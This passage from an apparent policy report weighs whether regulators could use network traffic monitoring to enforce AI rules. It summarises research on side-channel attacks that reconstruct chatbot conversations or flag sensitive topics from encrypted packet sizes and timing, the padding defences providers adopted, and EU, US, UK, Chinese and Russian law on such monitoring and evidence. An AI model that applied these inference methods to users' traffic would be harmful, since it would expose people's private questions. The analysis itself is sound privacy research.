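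Encrypting a message adds only a constant to its length:

size of the encrypted message = size of the text + a constant

When a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer can subtract the packet's fixed overhead to estimate the token's length. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned these lengths back into text. Millions of sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths, so the team trained a language model to choose a likely one, using the context of other sentences and the chatbot's usual style. They tested the method on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and revealed the topic of 55%.

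Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed piece of an answer. Many APIs also put several tokens in one packet, which hides the length of any single token. Some services have since reduced the weakness that *What Was Your Prompt?* describes.

However, *NetEcho* shows that the leak remains. The researchers examined seven common ways of deploying AI applications and found full defences in only one. They then used medical and legal applications as ordinary customers and saved each conversation with its traffic pattern. To reconstruct a stranger's conversation, their system found saved conversations with similar patterns and used a language model to write text to fit. It recovered about 70% of the information on average, covering both the user's question and the answer. The researchers aimed for text at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the result is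 closer to the gist than to a transcript.

The recordings a regulator would make to identify models are the same kind that *NetEcho* needs, so the regulator could easily end up with much of the material for this attack.

Even without reconstructing any text, an observer can sometimes recognise a question it already knows. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research on models sped up by speculative decoding, in which an observer could use the traffic to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent with more than 75% accuracy. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy for one of the four versions tested fell to 24%, still above the 2% expected from guessing.

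### Picking out a sensitive topic

An observer may only want to know who is asking about a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this for 28 models. They prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to every model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Their classifiers used only the sizes and times of the encrypted pieces of each answer, and they tested these classifiers on wordings of the money-laundering question that were not in the training data.

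The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For many models, packet sizes alone were enough.

The researchers then estimated precision if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. The table gives four of the models.

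| Model | Score in the test | Projected precision at 10% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (from OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

For 17 models, the classifier's projected precision was 100% when it had to catch no more than a fifth of the target conversations. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask a popular chatbot about a sensitive topic.

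The test was too small to establish that for such a rare topic. The published percentages imply that it contained only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among 2,300 questions is about 4.3 in 10,000, so precision at 50% recall would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or roughly 10%. That explains the sudden drop for GPT-4.1 mini. A projected 100% means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in this sample. Its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,300, which would put precision at 50% recall below 4%. Microsoft acknowledges that the figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

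The test also covered only one topic. Answers to "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Is it a crime to launder money?" are probably very similar, and few random Quora questions would be about anything close to money laundering. The result doesn't show whether a classifier could tell money laundering from tax fraud.

Even so, users are still at risk. McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy improved as they added training data, and they expect that an observer could be more confident after seeing several conversations by one person. If a regulator keeps its packet recordings, a better classifier could extract more from them in a few years than anyone can today. Wrong guesses can also do harm. Someone the classifier wrongly links to money laundering may not know they are under suspicion, and so may have no chance to explain.

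### Tasks and occupations

An observer can also learn what kind of work someone gives an AI model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* tested model identification on ten open-weight models and used the same recordings to recognise six kinds of request, such as summaries, code and logic puzzles. Its classifiers chose the right kind 67.4% of the time from the response packets alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They most often confused code with mathematics.

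Traffic from teams of AI agents was easier to interpret. In a benchmark of ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and bug fixing, the classifier identified the right one about 85% of the time. Without any information about packet sizes or data volumes, it was still right 54–59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the timing of the agents' work differed between tasks. Hiding packet sizes would therefore not be enough to hide the task.

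This was a closed-world test, and real offices do more than ten kinds of work. But a regulator usually knows what business a company is in, which narrows down the kinds of work its agents might be doing. If a law firm's agents suddenly start analysing contracts all day, an observer might guess that a client is about to buy another company.

Zhang and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. Their classifier, AgentPrint, first identifies a user's agents, then compares them with the work done in different occupations, assuming, for example, that software engineers use debugging agents more than nurses do. The researchers divided occupations into 12 groups and let the system make three guesses for each user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

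| Users | Right group among three guesses |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in occupations likely to use AI | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users across all 923 occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real users | 69.1% |

The results for real users are encouraging for an observer, but they rest on a small group of participants and on which agents those participants preferred to use. The system also identifies a broad group rather than a specific job, so it would not by itself show that somebody is a surgeon.

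Zhang and colleagues suggest that using an agent for diagnosing diseases could reveal that someone is a doctor, and that repeated use of such agents could reveal a medical condition. The traffic could look the same in both cases, so an observer could mistake a patient for a doctor or believe that a healthy doctor was ill.

### What a log of hostnames shows

A log of hostnames can reveal a lot about someone's habits, even without packet patterns. Hu and colleagues used such a log of student volunteers' traffic to work out when and for how long the students used AI tools.

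Most sessions lasted only a few minutes. Use peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., stayed high from 6 to 9 p.m., and rose slightly again around 1 a.m. During the last week of the semester, average use rose from about one hour a day per device to more than seven. Some of that time may have come from apps that contacted their servers without anyone typing, but the number of devices using AI also rose.

Few students mentioned the exam-week increase when the researchers asked about their habits. They may not have noticed it, or may not have wanted to discuss it, since some universities treat AI use as cheating. A log can therefore reveal behaviour that people wouldn't report.

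The study also includes an hourly chart of one device's traffic to ChatGPT. It shows heavy use from 3 to 4 p.m. and 8 to 10 p.m. on 13 May, the day before the last exam. The researchers didn't know who owned the device, but a classmate who knew the owner's schedule might have been able to guess.

The students had protections that the staff of a monitored company might not have. They signed a consent form, chose their own identification codes, and could switch off the recording at any time. The researchers didn't link the devices to names, whereas a regulator building a case against an organisation would need to link devices at least to the organisation.

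### When one record is one person

The number of daily connections to ChatGPT reveals little about any one person in a company with 500 employees, but in a one-person firm it shows how much that person used the service each day. A timed log could show when a self-employed translator starts work, which days she takes off, and whether she has begun working at night. If she works from home, it may also include the connections her daughter makes when asking ChatGPT homework questions. An office of five is only slightly better protected, because anyone who knows that four of them are on holiday can attribute the traffic to the fifth.

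The harm also depends on what people do for a living:

- **Doctors.** A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to an AI service. The tests in *NetEcho* included a medical application, and the recovered information could concern the patient, who never used the service and can't switch to a safer one.
- **Lawyers.** A classifier trained to find questions about money laundering would flag the lawyer of someone accused of it. If the lawyer has only one such client, the flag could reveal which case the lawyer was working on that evening.
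- **Journalists.** Microsoft warns that oppressive governments could look for conversations about protests, elections or journalism. A reporter's questions might reveal the subject of an investigation before publication and give its target time to destroy evidence.
- **Companies with trade secrets.** Zhang and colleagues warn that a company could infer a competitor's projects from the specialised agents it uses. If a regulator held such records for a whole industry, a leak would expose every company in it.

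In the first three cases, the traffic doesn't show why the person asked. A question about money laundering could come from a criminal, a bank's compliance officer or a law student.

### Ranking the designs by intrusion

A regulator can choose how much to record. The four designs below are ordered from least to most intrusive, assuming they cover the same connections for the same length of time.

| Design | What the regulator keeps | What it could learn about AI use | What else it could learn |
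|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname counts | Daily totals for a list of AI services | The service | How heavily the office uses it |
| Flow records | Addresses, times and total bytes of each connection | The service, if an address or matched name identifies it | Working hours, habits, large uploads |
| Full packet timing | Size, direction and time of every packet | Possibly the model | Topics, kinds of task, sometimes part of the text |
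| Decryption | Prompts, answers and account details | The model and often the purpose | Everything people typed |

The students' log had a time and a volume for every connection, so it is closer to the second design than to the first.

How much traffic an inspection covers can matter more for privacy than how detailed the records are. A year of flow records covering all of an office's internet traffic would show visits to the websites of clinics, trade unions and job boards, which an hour of more detailed packet timings from connections to a single AI company would not. A regulator could therefore limit the intrusion by discarding connections to anything other than AI companies before it stores any data.

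Full packet timing is the hardest design to justify because it exposes information about content but identifies commercial models too unreliably to support an accusation. Decryption is more intrusive, but it can establish which model the company requested and often what it used the model for. Hostname counts can't show either, but they can show that a government device contacted a banned service if someone keeps a separate count for each device.

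### How padding protects users and hides the model

McDonald and Bar Or notified providers of the weakness in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several did not reply.

OpenAI now adds a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed responses, filled with random text of varying length. The observer can still see the size of each message but can't tell how much of it belongs to the answer. Microsoft copied the method for the models on its Azure cloud, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". *NetEcho* describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, but it may rely on traffic recorded before this change.

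McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on GPT-4o mini at Azure, and two other defences on the same model at OpenAI:

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |

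None of the defences removed the leak. Sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the models tested other than GPT-4o mini, for which grouping tokens was unusually ineffective. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to be a practical threat. That is plausible for rare topics. In the main test, the models with scores between 90% and 94% had a projected precision of 2.3% or less at 10% recall. Microsoft's assessment is less reassuring for someone an observer already suspects.

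Padding also makes it harder to identify the model. In the tests on ten open-weight models, the best evidence of which model was running was the number of bytes in each burst, which random text would change. It isn't clear how much accuracy a classifier would lose, and a provider that pads in an unusual way might even be easier to identify. But two models from one company would probably be harder to tell apart.

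A government's data protection authority could therefore want AI companies to pad their messages, while an AI regulator that relied on packet patterns would want them to stop. If the companies stopped padding, anyone else who could see the packets, such as a criminal on the same café Wi-Fi or a foreign intelligence agency, would also find it easier to tell what people were discussing.

This conflict doesn't arise if the regulator only wants to identify the service. Padding a message doesn't change the server's name or address, so it can protect users while leaving an organisation's contact with ChatGPT visible. Microsoft also suggests that worried users choose responses that arrive all at once, which would hide the pace of the answer from anyone trying to identify the model.

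### The engineers' objection and the operators' case

In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes standards such as TLS, adopted *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. The document defines pervasive monitoring as widespread surveillance that collects content or metadata. It calls this an attack in the technical sense, whatever the motive, and says designers of internet protocols should make it harder where they can.

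An observer's motive is irrelevant because a protocol can't distinguish between observers. If a regulator can read a packet's size, so can everyone else on the path. This is a strong argument against any AI rule that depends on providers leaving their traffic easy to analyse. It is weaker against a targeted inspection of one company's gateway, which isn't pervasive in the way that a system recording 100,000 organisations to find 100 violators clearly is.

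Network operators also have good reasons to look at traffic. *DPMon* (Trevisan, 2025) lists planning capacity, checking the quality of users' connections and detecting security incidents. Campling and colleagues, who object to encrypting server names, add legal duties such as filtering harmful websites in schools. Even RFC 7258 states that networks should not be made unmanageable in response to surveillance.

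The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because few of these tasks require anyone to infer what a person is writing about. An operator can plan capacity from traffic totals. To deal with an infected computer, it needs to know which computer is infected, but not what the owner asked a chatbot. AI monitoring becomes harder to defend when it goes beyond identifying a connection's destination and uses the packets to infer its content.

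### Counting without naming anyone

A regulator that wants to know how common a service is doesn't need records about identifiable organisations. Ericsson's *GenAI data traffic today* (2025) measured 21 AI apps on one mobile operator's network for a week and reported shares of use and traffic. Kitsul reported Claude's rise on Princeton's network as a change in rank. Readers can't learn anything about a particular user from these figures.

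Totals can still expose people when the groups are small. If a town has one law firm, a total for "law firms in this town" describes that firm. If one new organisation joins the network, an observer can also estimate its contribution by subtracting yesterday's total from today's.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. The noise has to be large enough that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), who want to apply it to packet headers, give the standard definition. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one individual and any set of possible answers O,

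Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. δ allows a small exception to the rule.

Merlach and colleagues used this method when they measured Encrypted Client Hello on an Italian campus. They replaced the users' addresses with pseudonyms as the traffic arrived. They stored the logs only on the monitoring computer, which deleted them after two months. They exported only totals, which they got through DPMon, Trevisan's query tool.

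DPMon lets an analyst select traffic by the server's address, name or network, but not by the user's address. It calculates one number for each user, such as the bytes exchanged with a website, then combines those numbers into an average or a histogram and adds noise. Each query uses up part of a privacy budget, so the analyst can't cancel out the noise by repeating a query indefinitely.

Trevisan tested it on a week of traffic from a campus with about 21,000 students and staff. Almost 8% of users had visited Wikipedia, and the error was negligible when ε was 1 or more. Only about 0.2%, a few dozen people, had visited a physics forum, and the answer was stable only when ε was at least 5. A regulator checking a successful ban would face the same problem, because the count becomes less accurate as fewer people use the service.

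Such a tool could help a regulator decide whether a problem is large enough to investigate. It could not support a case against one organisation, because it is designed to hide each party's contribution. Suppose each organisation counts as one individual in the data, 0.1% of organisations use a banned service, and δ is zero. With ε = 1, any answer is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if a particular company uses the service as if it doesn't. Even the most incriminating answer could therefore raise the probability that the company uses it from 0.1% to only about 0.27%. With ε = 5, the upper limit is about 13%.

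Trevisan notes that DPMon can't export individual flow records, even anonymised ones. To accuse a company, the regulator would have to go back to the original logs. DPMon's differential privacy protects the answers it releases, but it doesn't protect those logs from someone with the power to demand them.

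## Would the law allow the monitoring, and would its results count as proof?

In the EU, an AI regulator almost certainly could not make internet providers monitor all their customers to enforce an ordinary AI rule. American and British law would also make this very difficult. Monitoring one suspected organisation is easier, especially on a network it runs itself. But even if the monitoring is lawful and flags the organisation accurately, that may not prove the organisation broke the rule.

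### Confidentiality of traffic data in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), known as the ePrivacy Directive, protects metadata as well as messages. It covers any data processed to convey a communication or bill for it. This clearly includes addresses and connection times, and probably packet sizes. Member states must prohibit anyone other than the users from tapping, storing or otherwise monitoring this data without the users' consent. Providers must erase or anonymise it once they no longer need it to transmit the communication, with exceptions for purposes such as billing.

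The directive also protects the legitimate interests of subscribers that are companies, so it still applies when a regulator monitors firms rather than people.

National laws can make exceptions for national security, defence, public security, criminal offences and unauthorised use of the communications system. Each exception must be necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The list does not include administrative offences, and the AI Act relies mainly on administrative fines. A government that wanted traffic data to enforce the Act would therefore struggle to find an exception that applies, unless its national law made breaching the Act a crime.

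### What internet providers may inspect

Internet providers must also follow the EU's net neutrality law, *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015), which requires them to treat all traffic equally. They can manage traffic for technical reasons, but must not monitor its "specific content" to do so. They can go further, for example by blocking a website, if a law or an order from a court or public authority requires it. That law or order must comply with EU law, so this exception does not override the ePrivacy Directive.

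A hostname may count as "specific content". *The New EU Net Neutrality Guidelines*, by epicenter.works, describes earlier guidance from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, that defined the term broadly enough to include domain names. Under that definition, a provider could sort traffic by IP address but not by the server name in the TLS handshake. The guidance applies less clearly to packet sizes and times, because they are not part of what a packet carries. The ePrivacy Directive protects them better.

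In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would replace much of the 2015 net neutrality regulation. Tech Policy Press reports that the proposal would repeal the article on equal treatment, and quotes a campaigner from epicenter.works who argues that it only partly restores the repealed rules. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Digital Networks Act* (2026), national governments, however, welcomed the preservation of the core net neutrality principles, but had not finished their first reading. At the end of October, Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, criticised a report that the European Parliament's lead negotiator had only recently proposed. The 2015 regulation therefore still applies.

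### General monitoring and the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has repeatedly rejected laws that made providers keep records on everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required them to store traffic data for six months to two years. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.

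The court ruled similarly on national laws in 2020, in the first of two cases brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a country generally can't order providers to retain everyone's traffic data to fight crime in general or to safeguard national security. However, a country facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable can order general retention for a limited period. A court or independent body must be able to review the order.

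The 2020 ruling also dealt with software that scans traffic data, as a classifier does. France had required providers to analyse their customers' connections automatically for signs of terrorism. The court allowed this only while the country faces the same kind of threat. It added that such analysis always has some margin of error, so a human must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

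The court describes threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Using an unregistered CV-screening tool falls far short of that. A government might make a better case if it had evidence that someone was using a hidden model to prepare an attack on the power grid. Even then, it could scan only temporarily, while a register of AI systems needs constant checking. The German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021) considers whether the same limit rules out permanent scanning for crimes such as child pornography. A missing AI licence would be a much weaker reason for scanning than such crimes.

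Classing the breach as a serious crime would not be enough either, because the court does not allow general retention of traffic data to fight serious crime. In 2022 it ruled on two French insider-dealing cases that relied on phone records obtained by the country's financial regulator. It held that France could not make providers keep everyone's traffic data for a year to combat insider dealing, even though the offence can lead to prison.

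### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

The second La Quadrature du Net case gave authorities more room. It concerned a French agency that pursues people who share films and music illegally. Copyright holders' organisations collected the IP addresses used for sharing, and the agency then asked internet providers for the subscribers' names. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), accepted this under several conditions:

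- Providers must keep names, IP addresses and other traffic data strictly separate, so that nobody can combine them into a profile of someone's private life.
- Officials may use an address only to identify its holder, and may not track which websites that person visits.
- When the same person is caught again, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link the name to the titles of the shared works. This review can't be fully automated.
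- An independent body must regularly check the system, including how reliably it detects offences.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) complains that the court has authorised mass access to identities for petty purposes, without prior review. That complaint is largely accurate for first offences. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* also describes a partial departure from the court's strict approach.

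The ruling would help an AI regulator identify people who run AI servers more than people who use AI services. Suppose an internet scan finds an unregistered model server, and running it is a criminal offence. The regulator already has the address and needs only a name, as the French agency did. But it would need a record of the websites people visit to find out who uses a banned chatbot, and the court did not allow officials to track those visits.

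New legislation may change what providers have to store. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) reported that a Commission proposal on data retention was expected in 2026. But the court's rulings rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds EU lawmakers, as *Digital Rights Ireland* showed.

### One suspected organisation in the EU

Authorities have more options against a single suspect. In a serious criminal case, they can have a provider preserve the suspect's existing traffic data before it is erased, and obtain it with prior approval from a court or independent body. For example, police could use these powers against someone suspected of generating sexual images of children. They would be acting under ordinary criminal law, so they would not need the AI Act.

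For an administrative breach, the organisation's own gateway is a more realistic source of evidence. The ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality duties apply to public networks and services, which an office network usually is not. The organisation still has to comply with data protection and employment law. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose company read his private messages. It told national courts to consider whether employees had been warned, how far the monitoring went and whether a milder method would have worked. It distinguished between monitoring the flow of communications and reading their content. A government that has banned DeepSeek from its devices could therefore defend logging hostnames more easily than fully decrypting traffic, provided it told staff about the logging.

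### Metadata and the American constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has often treated metadata as unprotected. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. The court held that this was not a search, because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. In *United States v. Forrester* (2007), a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to the IP addresses of websites a suspect visited and the total amount of data he exchanged, which is much the same information that a flow record contains.

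The Supreme Court has since made an exception for location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this to much shorter periods. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police had a warrant ordering Google to provide anonymised location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages and obtained the identities of three users. The court held that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered only about two hours and Google already held it.

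It is unclear whether *Chatrie* protects internet traffic. The court distinguished location data from "telephone numbers and bank records", which reveal less and which people share in a more ordinary sense of the word. A count of connections to ChatGPT is closer to a list of phone numbers. Detailed packet timings are harder to classify, because they can reveal the subject of a conversation and few users know they share them with their internet provider. A defendant could reasonably argue that analysing these timings is a search.

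### General monitoring in the United States

Statutes restrict the collection of metadata even where the Constitution allows it. The pen register statute bans devices or processes that record "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" without a court order, with exceptions for providers running their own networks. The judge must grant the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. This is a low standard, but an agency checking compliance with a civil rule couldn't get an order because its investigation isn't criminal.

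The statute also excludes the contents of communications. An investigator who used packet sizes to infer what someone asked a chatbot might therefore need a wiretap order, which is much harder to get. Whether such an inference counts as obtaining contents is debatable.

The National Security Agency (NSA) once collected internet metadata in bulk under a similar provision for foreign intelligence. It stopped in 2011, and since 2015 the law has required requests under that provision to name a specific target, such as a person, account or address. An AI regulator would find it hard to get broader powers than the NSA has.

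A regulator might instead ask a provider to list every customer who contacted a banned service in March. This resembles the search in *Chatrie*, which started with a place and worked back to the people there. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the Virginia warrant was specific enough and had adequate grounds, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. In a separate case, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that such location warrants are always unconstitutional because they are "general warrants", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

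The US Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider can voluntarily give the government, but it lets the provider share non-content records with private companies. This leaves a gap in privacy law, because the government may be able to buy the records from those companies. US military agencies have bought internet flow data from a commercial firm. An AI regulator could try the same, though bought data may be too incomplete to show what one organisation did.

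### Inspecting one American business

In a criminal case, prosecutors can get a pen register order for one company's connection. This could be relevant to the American rule on renting out AI chips, since wilfully breaking export controls is a crime.

Civil regulators usually rely on inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace-safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a business that refused him. A judge could approve the visit under a neutral plan for choosing which firms to inspect, even if the inspector had no reason to suspect that business. A future AI agency with inspection powers could likewise choose firms at random.

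Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court named only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels and struck down a city rule that made them show their guest registers to police on demand, without a chance to object first. A law that made every company hand over its gateway logs on demand would have the same defect. Firms that run very large data centres might one day count as closely regulated, but a dental practice that uses a chatbot would not.

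A ban on government devices is again the easiest case, because agencies can tell employees that they monitor official equipment. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of messages on an officer's work pager because the review had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive.

### Internet connection records in the United Kingdom

The UK has a law designed for evidence much like this. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a telecoms company to keep "internet connection records" for up to 12 months. These records show which internet services a device contacted, such as a chatbot's website, but not the individual pages or what the person typed.

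Only authorities listed in the Act can request communications data. The list includes the police, the intelligence agencies, the tax authority and some regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority. Parliament or the government would have to add an AI regulator to the list before it could make requests. An independent office normally has to approve each request. Local councils can't obtain internet connection records.

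In a targeted request, an authority can ask who used a known service at a known time, or which services a known person used. A request made to fight crime must meet a seriousness threshold, but for communications data the Act defines serious crime to include any offence by a company. If Parliament made it a criminal offence for a company to use an unlicensed model, a request could therefore meet the threshold even if the maximum penalty were a small fine.

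General searches are much more restricted. A 2024 amendment allows requests for everyone who used a named service during a specified period, and a regulator looking for users of a banned chatbot would want to make such a request. But only the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency can make these requests, and only for national security, related economic interests or serious crime.

The UK has also kept the EU's net neutrality rule in its own law, as *Safeguarding of open internet access*. Businesses can monitor their own networks for purposes such as checking compliance with regulations, as long as they make reasonable efforts to inform users.

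### China and Russia

China and Russia already have inspection equipment in their national networks, so the main question is who can use the results. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to help the police and state security agencies. Police regulations from 2018 also allow inspections of companies that use the internet, on site or remotely. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence except when police or prosecutors need to inspect it for state security or a criminal investigation. But Chinese courts do not strike down laws for breaching the constitution, so this protection is weak in practice.

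Chinese law is stricter about proof. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, an agency that uses electronic monitoring equipment to record an offence must have the equipment legally and technically reviewed, and must publish the equipment's location. The agency can't base a penalty on records that fail its review. The rule mainly affects devices such as roadside cameras, but its wording could also cover a network traffic classifier, and an agency using a secret filter would have trouble complying.

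In Russia, security services can connect directly to operators' networks through a system called SORM. They need a court order to intercept communications but do not have to show it to the operator. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this made the system particularly open to abuse. Operators must also store the contents of communications for up to six months and metadata for three years. Roskomnadzor's filters against VPNs have a separate legal basis in rules on network threats and blocking. A Russian agency that wanted to punish an organisation for using an AI service could probably obtain traffic data more easily than its Western counterparts, but it would still need an offence to charge the organisation with.

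### What a flag could support

A flag may justify a letter but not a penalty. The table applies common legal tests to two examples from the discussion of wrong flags. In the first, the regulator scans 100,000 organisations and 9% of the flags are correct. In the second, it checks only organisations that employees have complained about, and 98% of the flags are correct.

| Step | Usual test | Flag from the general scan | Flag after a complaint |
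|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for an explanation | Little or none | Enough | Enough |
| American search warrant | Fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Probably too weak alone | Possibly enough |
| Civil penalty | Breach more likely than not | Too weak | Supports contact with the service, but not the whole breach |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Too weak | Too weak alone |

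Courts do not convert these legal standards into exact percentages, and they don't always examine error rates as a statistician would. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog had signalled that there were drugs in a truck, but officers found none of the drugs it was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had wanted records of the dog's mistakes in the field. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that good results in controlled tests can be enough to justify a search, though the defendant can challenge them.

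A prosecutor might cite that case to defend a traffic classifier that scored well in laboratory tests. But the court trusted controlled tests partly because a dog that seems wrong in the field may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. Researchers can check a classifier's answers against the truth, and they have found that accuracy often falls sharply on new computers and newer traffic.

### How a defendant could contest the classifier

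A defendant could first try to have the evidence excluded because the authorities obtained it illegally. In its 2020 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that criminal courts must disregard evidence from unlawful general retention of data if the defendant can't comment on it effectively, the judges have no knowledge of the technical field, and the evidence is likely to have a major influence on the findings. Evidence from a secret classifier could easily meet all three conditions. American courts may be more willing to admit illegally obtained evidence. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found the location warrant unconstitutional but still admitted the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

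The defendant could also challenge the method. In American federal courts, expert evidence must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether a method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Identifying models from packets would do badly on several of these, since nobody has published an open-world error rate for commercial APIs. Matching a readable hostname to a published list would do much better, because another expert could repeat the check in minutes.

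Administrative agencies often apply looser rules of evidence than courts, but they still have to justify a penalty if the company appeals. The company may also ask to examine the software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant access to the source code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence. Source code alone would not be enough to examine a machine-learning classifier, because the classifier's behaviour also depends on its training data.

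Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when defendants lack such access. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, in cases that relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Many defendants could not get that evidence because the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults and did not disclose them.

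### Records that a court would need

A regulator that might go to court has to save more than the flag:

- the original packets or flow records, with exact times, port numbers and a hash to reveal later changes
- the version of the classifier or address list in use that day, and the threshold for a flag
- the training data, and test results on networks like the defendant's, including false-positive rates for traffic the classifier had never seen
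- the DNS answer or other evidence that linked the address to the service at that moment
- the legal authorisation, and a log of everyone who handled the data
- results that point the other way, such as days without a flag

Keeping some of these records conflicts with users' privacy. A regulator can protect users by deleting packet timings as soon as the classifier has run, but then the defendant's expert cannot retest the result. A reasonable compromise is to delete unflagged traffic immediately and seal flagged traffic until the case ends, with a court controlling access to it.

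### A visitor's phone

Suppose a government contractor has agreed not to use a particular chatbot. On a Tuesday afternoon, the contractor's internet provider lawfully records a 29-minute connection from the contractor's public IP address to that chatbot. The hostname is readable and belongs only to the chatbot, and the volume of data suggests a real conversation. Based on this record, the regulator writes to the contractor.

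The whole office shares one public address, so the firm's network manager looks up the port number and time in the gateway's records and traces the connection to a device on the guest Wi-Fi. The device's hardware address is not in the firm's inventory, which proves little, because modern phones often generate a new hardware address for each network. But the visitor book shows that a supplier's sales representative was in the building from 1:45 to 2:40 p.m., and the connection ran from 2:02 to 2:31. When the manager calls her, she confirms that she used the chatbot on her own phone to draft an email.

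The flag identified the service correctly and was wrong only about who used it. A test of the classifier would count it as a success, and better classification would not prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose the regulator monitors 1,000 contractors for a month with a perfect classifier. Staff at 10 of them use the chatbot, and at each of the other 990 there is a 5% chance that a visitor does. The regulator would flag the 10 violators and about 50 innocent firms, so only about 17% of the flagged firms would have broken the rule.

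The outcome could also depend on how long the firm keeps its records. If it deletes guest Wi-Fi logs after a week and the letter arrives after a month, it can't identify the phone. The regulator would normally still have to prove the breach in court, but the firm might accept a warning to avoid losing its contract. Keeping the logs longer would help the firm defend itself, but it would also mean storing more information about visitors. Even in the good outcome, the firm had to find out what a guest was doing on her phone and tell a regulator.

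American courts have dealt with a similar problem in copyright law. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued the owner of an adult care home because someone had used the home's internet connection to share a film. Residents and visitors could also use the connection. A federal appeals court held that being the registered subscriber was not enough to support the claim, since nothing else connected the owner with the sharing.

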